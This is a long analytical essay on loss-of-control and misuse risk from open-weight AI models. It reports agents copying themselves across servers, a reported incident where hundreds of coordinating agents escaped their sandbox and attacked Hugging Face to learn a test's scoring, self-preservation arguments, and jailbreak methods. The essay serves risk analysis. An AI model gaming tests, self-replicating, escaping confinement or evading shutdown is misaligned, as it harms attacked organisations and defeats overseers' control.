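| 1 in 1 million | 3 | 95% | 0.3% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.3 | 26% | 0.03% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.03 | 3% | 0.003% |

An attempt is almost certain in the first row and unlikely in the last. Both values of p are too small for us to choose between them from ordinary experience. Even when an attempt is almost certain, success remains very unlikely if each attempt has only a one in a thousand chance of succeeding. Success would be likely only with many more attempts or a much better chance for each one.

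Download counts are also a poor measure of how many people use a model. One person may download a model many times, a company's automated systems may download a new copy whenever they start a new machine, and many people who download a model never use it. But one company can download a model once and offer it to thousands of customers. The true N could be well above or below 3 million.

How large p is depends on what counts as trying. If typing "take over the world" counts, p is probably much higher than one in a million. If an attempt requires months of work and a computing budget, p may be far lower. People can easily slip from the first meaning to the second. ChaosGPT makes the first kind of attempt look inevitable, but only the second kind has much chance of success.

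The claim also depends on how long "eventually" is. Suppose a new group of users arrives every year and each group has a 3% chance of containing someone who tries. The chance of at least one attempt is 26% after ten years and passes 50% after 23. But the longer the period, the less likely it is that this probability, the models and the defences stay the same. A useful version of the claim needs a date, because without one it could never be shown to be wrong.

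### When attempts are not independent

The formula still works when most users would never try and a few are much more likely to. The chance of at least one attempt depends almost entirely on the average probability, as long as each person's probability is small and their decisions are independent.

Assuming that people decide independently works less well when the same influence acts on everybody. Bostrom points out that a destructive act becomes more likely once someone has drawn attention to it, so one famous attempt could inspire many others. A public failure or a long prison sentence could put people off. Attempts would then come in clusters. For the same average number of attempts, clustering raises the chance of none at all and the chance of a great many.

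Uncertainty about p has the same effect. Suppose p is equally likely to be one in a million or one in 100 million. The correct method is to calculate the chance of an attempt for each value, which gives 95% and 3%, and then average the results to get 49%. Averaging the two values of p before using the formula gives 78%, which is too high. A figure near 100% may therefore come from treating a guess about p as a measurement.

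Success depends even more on shared causes, because everyone who uses the same model relies on the same abilities. If there is a 90% chance that a model is too weak for anyone to succeed with, the chance that anyone succeeds is at most 10%, however many people try.

For example, suppose 10,000 people try and each has on average a one in a thousand chance of success. If the attempts are independent, at least one success is almost certain. But suppose instead that there is a 90% chance that the model is too weak for anyone to succeed, and a 10% chance that it is strong enough to give each person a one in a hundred chance. The average is still one in a thousand, but the chance that anyone succeeds is only about 10%.

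A large number of users can make an attempt nearly certain without making success likely. Success depends mostly on whether the model is capable of gaining power at all. The 10% limit in the example applies to one model, used as well as people know how to use it today. The limit rises if a stronger model comes out or someone finds a better way to use the old one, so the case for expecting an eventual success rests more on future improvements in AI than on the number of users.

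### Who would try

Bostrom lists several reasons why someone might destroy a city, including ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusions and a wish to see what would happen. Any of these could lead someone to start a power-seeking agent. Another possible motive is wanting AI to replace humans. Futurism's *Intelligence gives power. So who’s going to control that power?* reports that Bengio told CNBC that members of an elite technology "fringe" want this. Such people might have unusual skill and money, though wanting this is very different from acting on it.

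Most people who want power want it for themselves. Far more people would tell an agent to make them rich or influential than to destroy a city, so p is probably higher for this kind of goal than Bostrom's apocalyptic residual suggests. These people have a reason to keep the agent under their control, since they want to enjoy the results. A probably much smaller group, who want the AI itself to rule or who want general destruction, don't have that reason and would be more willing to let an agent run where nobody could stop it.

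The people most willing to cause a disaster may also be bad at it. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Alexander writes that most bioterrorists are "very bad at their job". The median non-state attack on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorist attacks killed no one, and the list omits people whom police caught before they released anything. If the same is true of people who would start a power-seeking agent, they are less likely to succeed than a typical user with the same model.

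However, a median barely reflects the rare competent group. Bostrom cites Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, and Al-Qaeda, both of which sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. Suppose that 99% of attempts have a one in 100,000 chance of success, and that the other 1% come from skilled groups with a one in ten chance. The average chance is about one in a thousand, as in the table, but the skilled groups account for about 99% of the expected successes. The number of attempts would then be a poor measure of the danger, since nearly all of them would be hopeless.

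AI could also weaken the link between malice and incompetence by supplying skills that the user lacks. A person who can't write a computer program can ask an agent to write one. The link would last longest for tasks where the user still has to do much of the work, such as laboratory experiments. It would probably weaken sooner for a power-seeking agent, because the user hands over most of the planning and work.

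Alexander thinks smaller disasters would give the world a warning before a much larger one, because AI would make attacks twice as deadly before it made them a thousand times as deadly, and he expects attacks to become more frequent at the same time. The main objection, which he raises himself, is that attacks are so rare and AI is improving so fast that there might be no attacks between those two points. The argument also fits terrorism better than power-seeking agents, because a terrorist attack that kills two people makes the news, while an agent that gathers money and computing power without hurting anyone might not.

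Deterring people may help more than Bostrom's analysis suggests. He estimates that halving the number of destructive people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would reduce the risk from technologies like easy nukes by only about 5% or 10%. Nobody knows how many such people it would take to devastate civilisation, so he treats the number as about equally likely to fall between 1 and 10, between 10 and 100, and so on. Halving the residual prevents disaster only if the number needed lies between half of the present total and all of it. On a logarithmic scale, that interval covers about 10% of a range from 1 to 1,000, and about 5% of a range from 1 to a million.

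Bostrom therefore looks for a general solution in surveillance close enough to intercept anyone who begins preparing such an act. He calculates that monitoring everyone on Earth would cost less than 1% of world output if the price fell to about $140 per person a year. He says little about the dangers of such a system because he considers them already well known.

But his estimate concerns technologies that almost always work for their users. When attempts rarely succeed, the chance that at least one succeeds is roughly proportional to the number of attempts. Halving the attempts in the first row of the table would cut that chance from 0.3% to 0.15%. If power-seeking agents usually fail, ordinary deterrence would reduce the risk considerably, provided it reaches skilled groups as well as those with little chance of success.

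### Developers and the unilateralist's curse

Nobody can misuse a private model until someone publishes or leaks its weights. The formula for users also applies to this earlier decision, with developers in place of users. There are far fewer developers, but each is much more likely to release the weights than a given user is to misuse them.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, study groups in which any one member can take an action that affects everyone. They assume that each member wants what is best for all, estimates the action's value with some error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. Even when the true value is negative, the action still goes ahead if the most optimistic member's estimate is above zero.

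Suppose that releasing a certain model would do harm equal to 1 on some scale, so its true value is −1, and that the developers' errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A developer wrongly judges the release to be good if its error is greater than 1, which has a probability of about 16%. With five independent developers, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is

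1 − (1 − 0.16)⁵ ≈ 58%.

With ten developers, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 82%, even if none of them is greedy or reckless. If the five developers decided by majority vote instead, at least three would have to make the same mistake, and the chance of that is about 3%. If they combined their evidence and acted on the average estimate, the chance of a mistake would be about 1%.

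Real developers are not independent, because they read the same research and run many of the same tests. If one misses a danger, the others may miss it too. If all five always made the same error, the chance of a harmful release would be 16%, the same as for one developer. The true figure would lie between 16% and 58% if each developer still had a 16% chance of error. But the calculation leaves out self-interest, and a company that earns money or prestige from a release may have a higher chance of error.

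Bostrom and colleagues suggest that group members can correct the bias by sharing their evidence, deferring to a vote or an existing law, or requiring a higher estimate before acting alone. Under one set of assumptions, the best minimum estimate is 0.54 for a group of two and 1 for a group of four. In the example above, raising the minimum from 0 to 1 would reduce the chance of a harmful release among four developers from about 50% to 9%, but it would also prevent some good releases.

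Bostrom and colleagues' examples of acting alone include Thomas Austin, who released a few rabbits in Australia in 1859 and helped to start a plague, and Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret papers about the Vietnam War. Most people in Ellsberg's position probably thought the papers should stay secret, so a majority vote might have kept them secret. Bostrom and colleagues admit that it is "not at all clear" their rule would have improved history. They reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures, and that the bias could be real even if it has usefully offset an older bias towards obedience. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes their admission central to its criticism.

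Like Ellsberg's leak, an open-weight release gives the public something that a few organisations would otherwise control. Like the rabbits, it can't be taken back, even if the model proves dangerous, whereas a developer that wrongly holds back a good model can publish it later, or another developer may publish a similar one. This difference is a good reason to demand stronger evidence before a release that would be the first of its kind. It is a much weaker reason when equally capable weights are already public, because one more release then changes less.

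### Power-seeking without being told

An agent may seek power even if nobody tells it to. Money, computing capacity and influence are useful for many goals, so the most effective plan an agent finds may include getting them. The agent may also try to avoid being switched off, since it can't finish its task once it's off. Vice mentions the standard thought experiment, the "paperclip maximizer", in which an AI with the harmless goal of making paperclips uses up all the Earth's resources.

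In *Should AI Be Open?*, Alexander notes that when Google Maps tells someone to drive off a cliff, Google fixes the program. He argues that a sufficiently powerful AI with a faulty goal might try to prevent such a fix, because changing the goal would make the original one less likely to be achieved. *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (Bengio, 2025) discusses self-preservation and deception as risks of today's approach to building agents.

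This argument is stronger for some goals than for others. An agent told to book a train ticket gains almost nothing from a second computer, and its quickest plan is to book the ticket directly. An agent told to earn as much money as possible can always use more resources. The argument is strongest when the goal has no upper limit, the agent has a long time to work, and nothing in its instructions or training discourages it from taking more than it needs.

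ChaosGPT is a poor test of whether AI agents seek power as a means to other goals. Its generated text did treat power as a means of getting a weapon, but the user had described the agent as power-hungry and asked for global dominance. A better test would give an agent a harmless, open-ended goal and check whether it gathers resources it doesn't need. The Decoder reports that ChaosGPT planned to manipulate people only within the law. Training may have left the model with some reluctance to break rules even in that role. Someone who removes a model's refusals could weaken this reluctance too, even if they only want the model to stop declining harmless requests.

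If ordinary goals can lead to power-seeking, counting only malicious users misses some cases. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one in a thousand of the 3 million users sets an agent to make as much money as it can, and that one in a thousand of those agents starts gathering resources in ways its user never intended. That gives three cases, the same as the number of expected attempts in the first row of the table, even though none of these users wants to cause harm. They would usually want to stop such an agent, however, and could do so if they noticed in time. A user who had asked for power-seeking would be more likely to help the agent continue.

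## What would a model with that goal need to cause serious harm?

An agent told to gain power would need the skill to pursue that goal for weeks or months, computers to run on, money, a way to survive attempts to shut it down, and some advantage over the people and AI systems opposing it. In laboratory tests, open-weight models have broken into poorly protected servers and launched working copies of themselves there. These tests don't show that the models could do the same against real defences, fund themselves, or survive for long against people trying to stop them.

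A model would need everything on the list at once to gain lasting power, but it could cause smaller harms with less. To empty one hospital's bank account, an agent needs skill and a few hours of computing, but it doesn't need to keep running through a police investigation.

The evidence on most of these abilities is thin. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. They assessed whether each study measured the right thing, covered all of it, and had results that would apply in real conditions. No study did well on the last criterion. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a description of the strength of the evidence, not an estimate of probability. They called the evidence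 on autonomous replication, in which an agent copies itself to other machines without help, "speculative" because they had only two studies, with conflicting results.

The review covers models released up to mid-2025, and only cases in which people do not intend to lose control. When a user wants an agent to seek power, the agent's capabilities matter more than its own inclinations, and several tests from 2026 measure those capabilities more directly.

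### Skill over long tasks

Gaining power would take a long series of steps, and an agent can fail at any of them. If it has a 99% chance of completing each step and can't recover from a failure, it has about a 72% chance of finishing 32 steps, but a 0.004% chance of finishing 1,000. With a 99.9% chance per step, it would finish 1,000 steps 37% of the time. Real agents can often notice a mistake and try again, but some mistakes can't be undone, such as a suspicious payment that leads a bank to call the police.

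The length of task that AI agents can complete has doubled roughly every four months, according to research by METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, cited in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that in 2025 open models lagged closed ones by four months on a general index of benchmarks, but by up to eight months on METR's tests of task length. AISI says this may be because developers tune open models for well-known benchmarks, or because open models struggle more with long tasks.

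At that rate of doubling, a model four months behind the best closed model can complete tasks half as long, and a model eight months behind can complete tasks about a quarter as long. Kimi K3's results are consistent with this, since it got about halfway through a simulated network attack that the best American systems nearly finished. Nobody knows how long a task an agent would have to complete to gain power, but it would probably be far longer than that simulation.

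### What OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face

The clearest case of AI agents working together against a real organisation involved closed models. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face disclosed an attack on its systems. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out between July 11 and 13, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR also investigated and reported in August that the agents were taking a test of hacking skill, and that OpenAI was supposed to have isolated them from one another. Instead, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

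Nobody had told these agents to seek power. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked. They broke into another organisation's computers as a step towards a narrow goal, as people who worry about power-seeking would expect. The case is also much stronger evidence than ChaosGPT of what agents can do, because the target was real and hundreds of agents coordinated without a person organising them.

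But the incident tested skill much more than the other requirements. The agents ran on OpenAI's computers at OpenAI's expense, so they did not have to find money or somewhere to run, and OpenAI could act against them directly once it knew what they were doing. The case also doesn't show that an open-weight model could do as much. If open models keep trailing by four to seven months on cyber tasks, one with similar hacking skill might appear between November 2026 and February 2027. That estimate is rough, because the tests behind it did not measure how well hundreds of agents coordinate, and a laboratory may be using models it has not yet released.

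### Computing power

Anyone who runs Kimi K3 privately needs enough memory for all its parameters. At 4 bits each, or half a byte, they take

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes.

An Nvidia H200, a processor used in AI data centres, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so holding the 1,400 gigabytes of weights takes at least ten H200s.

The number of processors needed depends heavily on how many bits store each parameter, and users have disagreed about that figure. In *Deploy guide & hardware requirements for Kimi-K3*, a discussion on Hugging Face, one user insisted that the published weights use 16 bits per parameter. At that size, they would fill 5.6 terabytes and need 40 processors. However, Moonshot AI's specifications for the model list a 4-bit format called MXFP4, as does SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks AI hardware. In this format, each block of 32 numbers also shares an 8-bit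 scaling factor, which brings the average to 4.25 bits. The weights then take about 1.49 terabytes, which raises the minimum from ten processors to eleven.

Eleven processors leave only about 60 gigabytes of working memory, which the model needs to keep track of the text it is processing. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 processors. At the $3 per processor-hour assumed earlier, the minimum of eleven would cost roughly $800 a day, and the recommended 64 would cost about $4,600.

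The number of agents a cluster of this size can run at once depends on the work they do. If 64 processors could run 300 agents, the 1,200 agents in OpenAI's test would need 256 processors. Renting that many would cost $55,000 for three days, about as long as the attack on Hugging Face lasted, or $6.7 million for a year. A well-funded criminal group could probably pay for the short attack, but a long campaign would require a steady income or a rich backer.

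Someone who wants advice on making one weapon needs far less computing power than a power-seeking campaign would. They might ask a few hundred questions over several weeks, which would take a few hours of processing on a rented cluster, or longer on a smaller model at home. They would supply the materials and do the laboratory work themselves, so they would not need many copies of the model running day and night. A shortage of processors is therefore a serious obstacle to a power-seeking campaign but hardly any obstacle to this kind of misuse. Publishing weights also affects the two dangers differently, because a download gives people the model's knowledge at almost no cost but does not include processors.

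This limit matters less for smaller models. Air and colleagues ran Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba, on a single A100 processor, which rents for $1 to $2 an hour. Renting one for a full year would cost less than $18,000. The researchers estimate the model would also fit on the best consumer graphics cards. However, a model of this size is likely to be worse than Kimi K3 at planning a long campaign.

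### Money

A user can pay an agent's costs. An agent without that funding would have to earn or steal about $800 a day, after its other expenses, to keep Kimi K3 running on eleven processors. With Qwen3.6-27B, it would need less than $50 a day, which even a minor fraud could bring in.

In AISI's tests in the third quarter of 2025, the five leading models did better at obtaining money and computing power than at later stages of self-replication. The tasks included passing financial companies' identity checks and buying processing time from a cloud company. AISI simplified the tasks, so a model that passed might still fail with a real bank. The results also don't show how much a model could earn or how long it could continue before someone froze its account.

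Agents already have more ways to handle money than ChaosGPT did. AISI examined more than 1,000 publicly listed tools that connect AI systems to financial services. Among those that appeared between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share let an agent carry out transactions instead of only reading data. Such tools make ordinary business easier, but they may also make a rogue agent's payments harder to distinguish from those of legitimate agents.

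An agent could also persuade people to give it money or act on its behalf. AISI measured how much conversations with AI changed people's views on political issues, and found that small open models trained specifically to persuade could rival larger, more expensive ones. This is some of the best evidence that an ability relevant to gaining power does not require the strongest closed models. But many people who would change their answer to a survey question would not transfer their savings to a stranger.

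The criminal cases are more realistic but less informative about agents. The scam network in Cambodia used ChatGPT, but people ran the business, controlled the bank accounts and decided whom to target.

### Surviving attempts to shut it down

An agent on a single machine stops when someone turns that machine off. It would be much harder to stop if it could copy itself to other machines. In 2024, METR described "rogue replication" as a distinct threat, in which agents acquire resources and evade shutdown.

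AISI tests this ability with RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations of separate skills. The best model from early 2023 had a success rate below 5% on 11 of them. By the summer of 2025, two models had passed 60% on those 11. AISI tested both open and closed models but did not name those two. They were probably closed, since open models trailed at the time.

AISI thinks current models are unlikely to escape control in the real world, despite a score of 60% on separate tasks, because they would have to complete several actions in sequence without anyone noticing. An agent with a 60% chance at each of four stages, for example, would complete all four only 13% of the time. The leading models were also weakest at copying themselves onto a new machine and keeping their access to it, the skills that matter most for survival.

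Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported that AISI had not found models trying to copy themselves spontaneously. Other experiments have produced such attempts by putting agents under pressure. Air and colleagues describe one in which more than half of the models tried to copy themselves when they had a demanding job and access to a cluster of computers. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) introduces a harsher version, in which an automated process keeps shutting down the services that an agent runs. These experiments matter for accidents rather than deliberate misuse, because a person who wants an agent to spread can just tell it to.

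Air and colleagues, who work with the nonprofit Palisade Research, gave agents that instruction. Each agent had to break into a server, copy a model and its software onto it, and get the copy to answer questions. RepliBench tests such skills separately, but these agents had to complete the whole sequence.

| Model | Type | Working copies, excluding refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Open-weight | 0 of 25 |
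| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Open-weight | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Open-weight | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open-weight | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.1 | Closed | 0 of 85 |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | Closed | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 29 of 36 (81%) |

Qwen3.6-27B did as well as GPT-5.4, but the samples are small, and either model's true success rate could be from about 20% to nearly 50%. The improvement between generations is clearer, with Claude rising from 6% for Opus 4 to 81% for Opus 4.6 nine months later. Refusals made a large difference for some models. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B declined 77 of its 124 runs, but describing the task differently could get past such refusals, and a modified variant might not refuse at all.

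The researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They gave one instruction to Qwen3.6-27B, which was running on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a server in the United States, and the copies then copied themselves to servers in Finland and India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened. The researchers then ended the experiment, although the last copy could still have continued.

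Air and colleagues had made the task easy in important ways. Every server had a single, simple flaw, a suitable processor and no defensive software, and the agent knew where to find it. Few servers on the internet have such processors, and the researchers think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would probably be finding ones that an agent could also reach and break into.

### How fast copies could spread

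The spread of copies resembles an epidemic. If a copy tries to copy itself *a* times before someone shuts it down, and each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, it produces *a* × *s* new copies on average. The population grows if this average is above 1 and dies out if it stays below 1.

When Air and colleagues tested copies of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B against new servers, the copies replicated themselves in 6% to 9% of attempts. At those rates, each copy would need 12 to 17 attempts to produce more than one new copy on average. A successful attempt took 30 to 60 minutes. The researchers cite a figure from the security firm Mandiant that companies typically take ten days to detect an intruder. At one attempt an hour, a copy could make 240 attempts in that time, so a success rate of 0.5% would be enough for the number of copies to grow.

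That calculation assumes there is always another suitable server to attack, but the copies would soon be competing for the same few machines. The ten-day figure also probably overstates how long a copy would go unnoticed, because it describes intruders in general. A copy of a language model has to move tens of gigabytes of data and keep an expensive processor busy, and the company paying for that processor is likely to notice the slowdown. But Air and colleagues point out that large transfers and busy processors are normal at AI companies, so those companies may have more trouble noticing an unwanted copy than a hospital would.

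The open-weight models that can spread most easily are worse at planning than larger ones. Qwen3.6-27B can move to a machine with one processor, but it is less capable than Kimi K3. Kimi K3 would have to take over at least eleven processors that work together. Such clusters are much rarer, and their owners watch them closely. This tradeoff gives defenders some protection for now, but small models keep getting better.

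An agent doesn't need to spread while its operator is willing to keep it running. If it runs on the operator's own computer, there is no cloud company to detect it, and it may attract no attention until it acts against a victim. After that, it could keep running for as long as the operator stays hidden. Copies on other people's machines would matter mainly if the operator were arrested or changed their mind.

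METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) helps to show what a willing operator contributes. METR studied whether the most capable agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had all three for a small deployment, but lacked the means to make it very hard to stop. It expected this to change substantially within months.

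A user with a private copy of an open-weight model can supply the motive and much of the opportunity, so the model needs only the means. METR's finding about means covered some of the strongest models in the world, so open-weight models from the same period probably could not have sustained a robust deployment either. If they lagged by four to eight months, they would have reached the tested models' level between June and November 2026, or later if the companies' internal models were well ahead of their public ones.

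### An advantage over the opposition

An agent that survives still has to beat companies, governments and other AI systems with far more resources. A group that starts with 256 processors would have to double in size 12 times to reach a million. Each doubling costs more money and uses more machines, which gives someone another chance to notice. The agent would also usually run on a weaker model than its strongest opponents have.

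Greater resources don't protect everyone equally. A company with the best defensive AI can repair its own software, but a small hospital may take months to install the same repair, and the agent can attack the hospital instead. Some harms are also much easier to cause than to stop. If an agent helped a group release a dangerous pathogen, the authorities could not undo the release by running more copies of a better model. An agent could therefore do serious harm even if it had no realistic chance of gaining lasting power.

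Researchers disagree about where loss of control is most likely, and the balance of resources is central to that disagreement. Many think loss of control is mainly a problem for the laboratories that build the strongest models, because they expect dangerous abilities to appear there first. That would give the world time to respond before an open-weight model caught up. They also expect the laboratories' models to help with defence.

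Buck Shlegeris studies how developers can keep control of AI systems they don't fully trust. He thinks the world is better off if some developers, preferably the more powerful ones, have models that they control or that share their aims, even while others run misaligned models without safeguards. The controlled models can defend against attacks, and they can compete with the uncontrolled ones for resources and in research to keep them from getting ahead.

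This argument applies best to an agent that tries to accumulate power slowly, because competition can keep such an agent small. It applies less well to a sudden attack on a poorly defended target. It also depends on careful developers staying ahead and sharing their defences with people who can't build their own.

### Whether laboratories would give a warning

Critics of the view that loss of control is mainly a laboratory problem doubt that laboratories would warn others in time. A company under commercial pressure may not publish a worrying result about an unreleased model. Researchers also disagree about what would count as a serious warning. Even after a clear warning, other companies could keep publishing weights, and some people running them would take no precautions.

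Recent changes to company policies partly support the critics. Anthropic once treated the ability to replicate autonomously as a trigger for stronger safeguards, but it loosened that standard in 2024 and dropped the trigger in 2026, as Air and colleagues recount. OpenAI moved the same ability to a research category that no longer delays a release. The companies may have had good reasons, since copying is only one part of escaping control. But a model could now become much better at self-replication without triggering a formal response under either company's policy.

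METR's access to four laboratories is evidence on the other side, because the companies let outsiders examine internal models and had no right to approve the final report. Still, each company could withdraw without METR telling the public, and could remove private information before publication. METR acknowledges holding back some unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor important to its conclusions, partly because it depends on good relations with the companies.

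In the Hugging Face case, the warning came from the victim, which disclosed the attack before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents. An alarm at one laboratory evidently does not stop releases at others. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights eleven days after the disclosure, and Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August. Neither model matched the best closed ones, so publishing them was not necessarily reckless.

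### Whether open release makes loss of control worse

Tse and colleagues left loss of control out of their framework for lack of evidence that open release makes it worse, but they promise to add it if such evidence appears. They still consider the danger real, since loss of control is among the unacceptable outcomes they adopt from a companion framework.

The Palisade experiment provides some evidence that open weights make it easier for a model to copy itself. Air and colleagues had the Claude and GPT agents copy Qwen's weights because those agents had no access to their own. A closed model that tried to escape would first have to steal its weights from a well-guarded company, while an open-weight model already has access to a complete copy of itself. In some runs, without anyone suggesting it, agents downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of transferring them from the first machine.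 A closed agent that wanted to keep working outside its laboratory could also install an open model to carry on in its place, though usually a weaker one.

This evidence covers one obstacle and comes from servers with no defences, so it doesn't show how much open release changes the chance of a disaster. If finding suitable servers and planning a long campaign are the hardest parts, removing the need to steal weights may make little difference today. It would matter more once open-weight models could handle the other steps.

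Stronger evidence may be hard to get in advance. Uuk and colleagues note that researchers may have no responsible way to run realistic tests of the most dangerous abilities. For example, nobody can responsibly release a self-copying agent onto the internet to see whether the authorities can stop it. A developer who waits for proof under real conditions may therefore get it only from an accident. However, the difficulty of testing is not evidence of danger, and researchers can reduce the uncertainty by using isolated networks that have proper defences, few suitable processors and people trying to remove the agent.

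For now, the laboratories have the most capable agents, and the Hugging Face attack is a better documented failure of control than anything involving an open-weight model. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to work out that its own agents were responsible. This evidence supports the view that the more immediate danger is in the laboratories. It also weakens Shlegeris's case for relying on them, which requires the strongest models to be under control.

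## How much risk does open release add, and how much does it help defenders?

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond the risk from models and tools people already have. If a model explains how to pick a lock, and so does the first page of search results, publishing the model adds almost nothing to the risk of burglary. Marginal risk can be negative if a release helps defenders more than attackers.

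### Six steps for assessing marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, adapted a method from computer security to assess the marginal risk of open-weight models. It has six steps, which can be illustrated with phishing, where a criminal sends emails that trick people into revealing passwords:

1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model and how. A small gang might use it to write a personal email to every employee of a company.
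2. Estimate the existing risk. Criminals sent convincing phishing emails long before language models existed.
3. List the existing defences, such as email filters.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. If the filters catch the model's emails as often as human ones, the release may add little.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against any new risk, perhaps by using the same model to build better filters.
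6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as whether filters will improve as fast as models do.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies, each about a different kind of misuse, and found six of them incomplete. Four studies, on phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons, had no evidence of marginal risk. The biological study, for example, found that an open model could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but the same information was already on the internet. On their own, the studies don't show that open models increase the risk, though this doesn't make their findings wrong.

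Kapoor and colleagues also made two preliminary assessments. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the new ones too, but considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent. People can fine-tune open models to depict a particular person and run them on an ordinary laptop, and nobody can recall the models already in circulation. Platforms can take down the images and the custom models made to produce them, but offenders can move to anonymous or encrypted channels.

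The framework doesn't weigh risks against benefits or cover dangers nobody has thought of. It also leaves out AI takeover, which Kapoor and colleagues call speculative, but its steps could still apply to a power-seeking agent. The existing risk would include agents running on closed models, as ChaosGPT did, and the marginal risk would come mainly from people whom a closed service would have refused or cut off.

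### What has changed since 2024

Kapoor and colleagues' 2024 assessment of sexual images has held up well, since open-weight models now appear to dominate the production of synthetic child abuse imagery. But their assessment of software flaws is out of date. They knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the search for flaws with open models, and they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence.

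Models have since become much better at this work. During the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents found a previously unknown flaw in the software meant to confine them and used it to reach the internet, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026). Those agents ran on closed models, but GLM-5.3's results in Anthropic's tests suggest open-weight models are not far behind. The assumption about access also looks weaker, because closed services refused to help Hugging Face investigate the attack.

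### An example with 1,000 attacks

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attacks a year and 2% succeed, or 20 attacks. A new open-weight model raises the success rate to 3%, adding ten successful attacks. But if defenders also use the model and cut the new rate by 40%, 18 attacks succeed, two fewer than before the release.

In general, if the success rate is s₀ before the release and s₁ when only attackers use the model, defenders have to cut s₁ by more than

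1 − s₀/s₁

for the release to reduce the number of successful attacks. Here that is 1 − 2/3, or about 33%. Supporters and critics of open release mostly agree that a capable model helps both attackers and defenders. They disagree about whether the defenders' gain is big enough to pass this threshold.

The result also depends on assumptions that are easy to miss. The figures below are invented, and each row after the second changes one of the second row's assumptions.

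| Assumption | Successes without the release | Successes with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only attackers use the model | 20 | 30 | +10 |
| Defenders use it too, and cut the new rate by 40% | 20 | 18 | −2 |
| The model makes attacks cheaper, so there are 20% more | 20 | about 22 | +2 |
| The defences start working halfway through the year | 20 | 24 | +4 |
| Closed models would have cut successes by 30% anyway | 14 | 18 | +4 |

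The last row applies the idea of marginal risk to defence as well. People who argue that attackers could have used other tools should also ask whether defenders could have. If defenders could already do most of the same work with closed models, only the remaining work counts as a benefit of the open release.

Counting successes gives every attack equal weight. That is reasonable for stolen passwords but not for pandemics, because preventing a thousand frauds would not make up for one engineered virus that spreads around the world.

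### What attackers could use instead

Attackers can also use closed models, whose safeguards often fail. WXXI News reports that writing a request as a poem can be enough to jailbreak one. Some companies also let customers fine-tune closed models by uploading examples, which the company uses to train a private version without handing over the weights. Kapoor and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which this kind of fine-tuning weakened a closed model's safeguards. A company can screen the examples and close the account, but it has to recognise the problem first.

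The marginal risk of an open release therefore depends on how many attackers the closed services stop. Leaving defenders aside, suppose a closed model would raise an attacker's success rate from 2% to 4%, but its safeguards keep three-quarters of attackers from using it. If 1,000 attackers each try once without an open release, the 750 who are blocked from the model succeed 15 times and the other 250 succeed ten times, for a total of 25. An open model that raises the blocked group's success rate to 3% brings the total to 32.5. The release adds 7.5 successes, compared with the ten it would add if the safeguards blocked every attacker.

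If a closed model's safeguards stopped nobody, releasing a weaker open model would add no risk, because every attacker would already be using the closed one. So as closed services get better at stopping misuse, the marginal risk of open models rises, even if the open models stay the same. The evidence on current safeguards is mixed. US government investigators got plans for terrorist attacks from four leading chatbots, but the simple techniques that defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards failed against Claude's in Anthropic's cyber tests.

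Attackers can also use older open-weight models. Suppose five developers release models in turn, and each model raises the success rate of attacks by 0.2 percentage points over the one before. Each release adds two successes per 1,000 attacks, and the five together add ten. A developer deciding whether to publish one model can reasonably compare it with what is already public, since holding it back would not remove the others. A government setting policy for all such releases should compare the whole series with what would happen without it.

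The third alternative is the internet, where much dangerous information is already available, as Kapoor and colleagues point out. But finding, understanding and applying that information are separate skills, and a model might help with them even if it reveals nothing secret. The best way to test this is to give some people a model and others only the internet, then compare what they can do.

### A laboratory trial with novices

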